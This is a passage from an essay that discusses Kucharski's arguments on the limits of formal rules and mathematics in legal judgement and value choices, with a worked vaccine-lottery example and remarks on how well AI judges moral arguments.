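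Kucharski's example shows a limit of fixed rules, not of intelligence, since the judges had to use their intelligence wherever the legal code gave no answer. Formal proof has the same limit as the code, because Lean can't check that a definition of "negligence" matches what people mean by the word. Language models, unlike the code, have learned from legal arguments about unclear cases and can discuss one without axioms. Tests on legal work are needed to measure how well they do this. The example is a much better argument against a system that knows *only* formal proof, because such a system would be stuck whenever a case didn't fit its definitions.

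Another of his examples may even support the mathematicians. Voltaire complained that French courts added up "quarter proofs" and "eighth proofs", so that eight pieces of hearsay, all echoes of one groundless rumour, made a full proof. Suppose one rumour doubles the odds that the accused is guilty. Eight independent reports of the same strength would multiply the odds by $2^8=256$, but eight echoes of one report still only double them. The courts used bad mathematics, and we can use better mathematics to explain their mistake. But finding out whether the witnesses all heard the story from the same person still requires gathering facts.

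Kucharski's argument is strongest when he turns to what people want. He asks what is "good", "fair" and "equal", and says that mathematics can't decide where we are going. Imagine 1,000 doses of a vaccine for a town of 5,000 old people and 5,000 young ones. Without it, 5% of the old and 0.1% of the young will die, and the vaccine works perfectly. If the old get all the doses, it saves 50 lives. If everyone enters a lottery, each group gets about 500 doses, and the expected number of lives saved is

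$$500\times 0.05+500\times 0.001=25.5.$$

The lottery gives everyone the same chance, and the other plan saves about twice as many people. A calculation can show how many more people would die under the lottery, but not whether equal treatment justifies those deaths.

More intelligence wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. Two equally clever doctors can agree on every number and still disagree about the lottery. A machine that can't *prove* which plan is right is in the same position, so this inability can't be what separates it from a generally intelligent person. Kucharski cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed in 2022 that even developers who could make AI do exactly what they wanted would still have to agree on what to want.

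But good judgement about values is partly an ability, which some people have more of than others. A good adviser can see that a client's two aims conflict, foresee which choice the client will regret, and tell a strong moral argument from a weak one. AI could be bad at this while being excellent at proofs. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is more direct evidence of such a weakness than the history of the Prussian Code. The evidence is limited because researchers can only compare a model's scores with those of human experts, who disagree on questions like the lottery.
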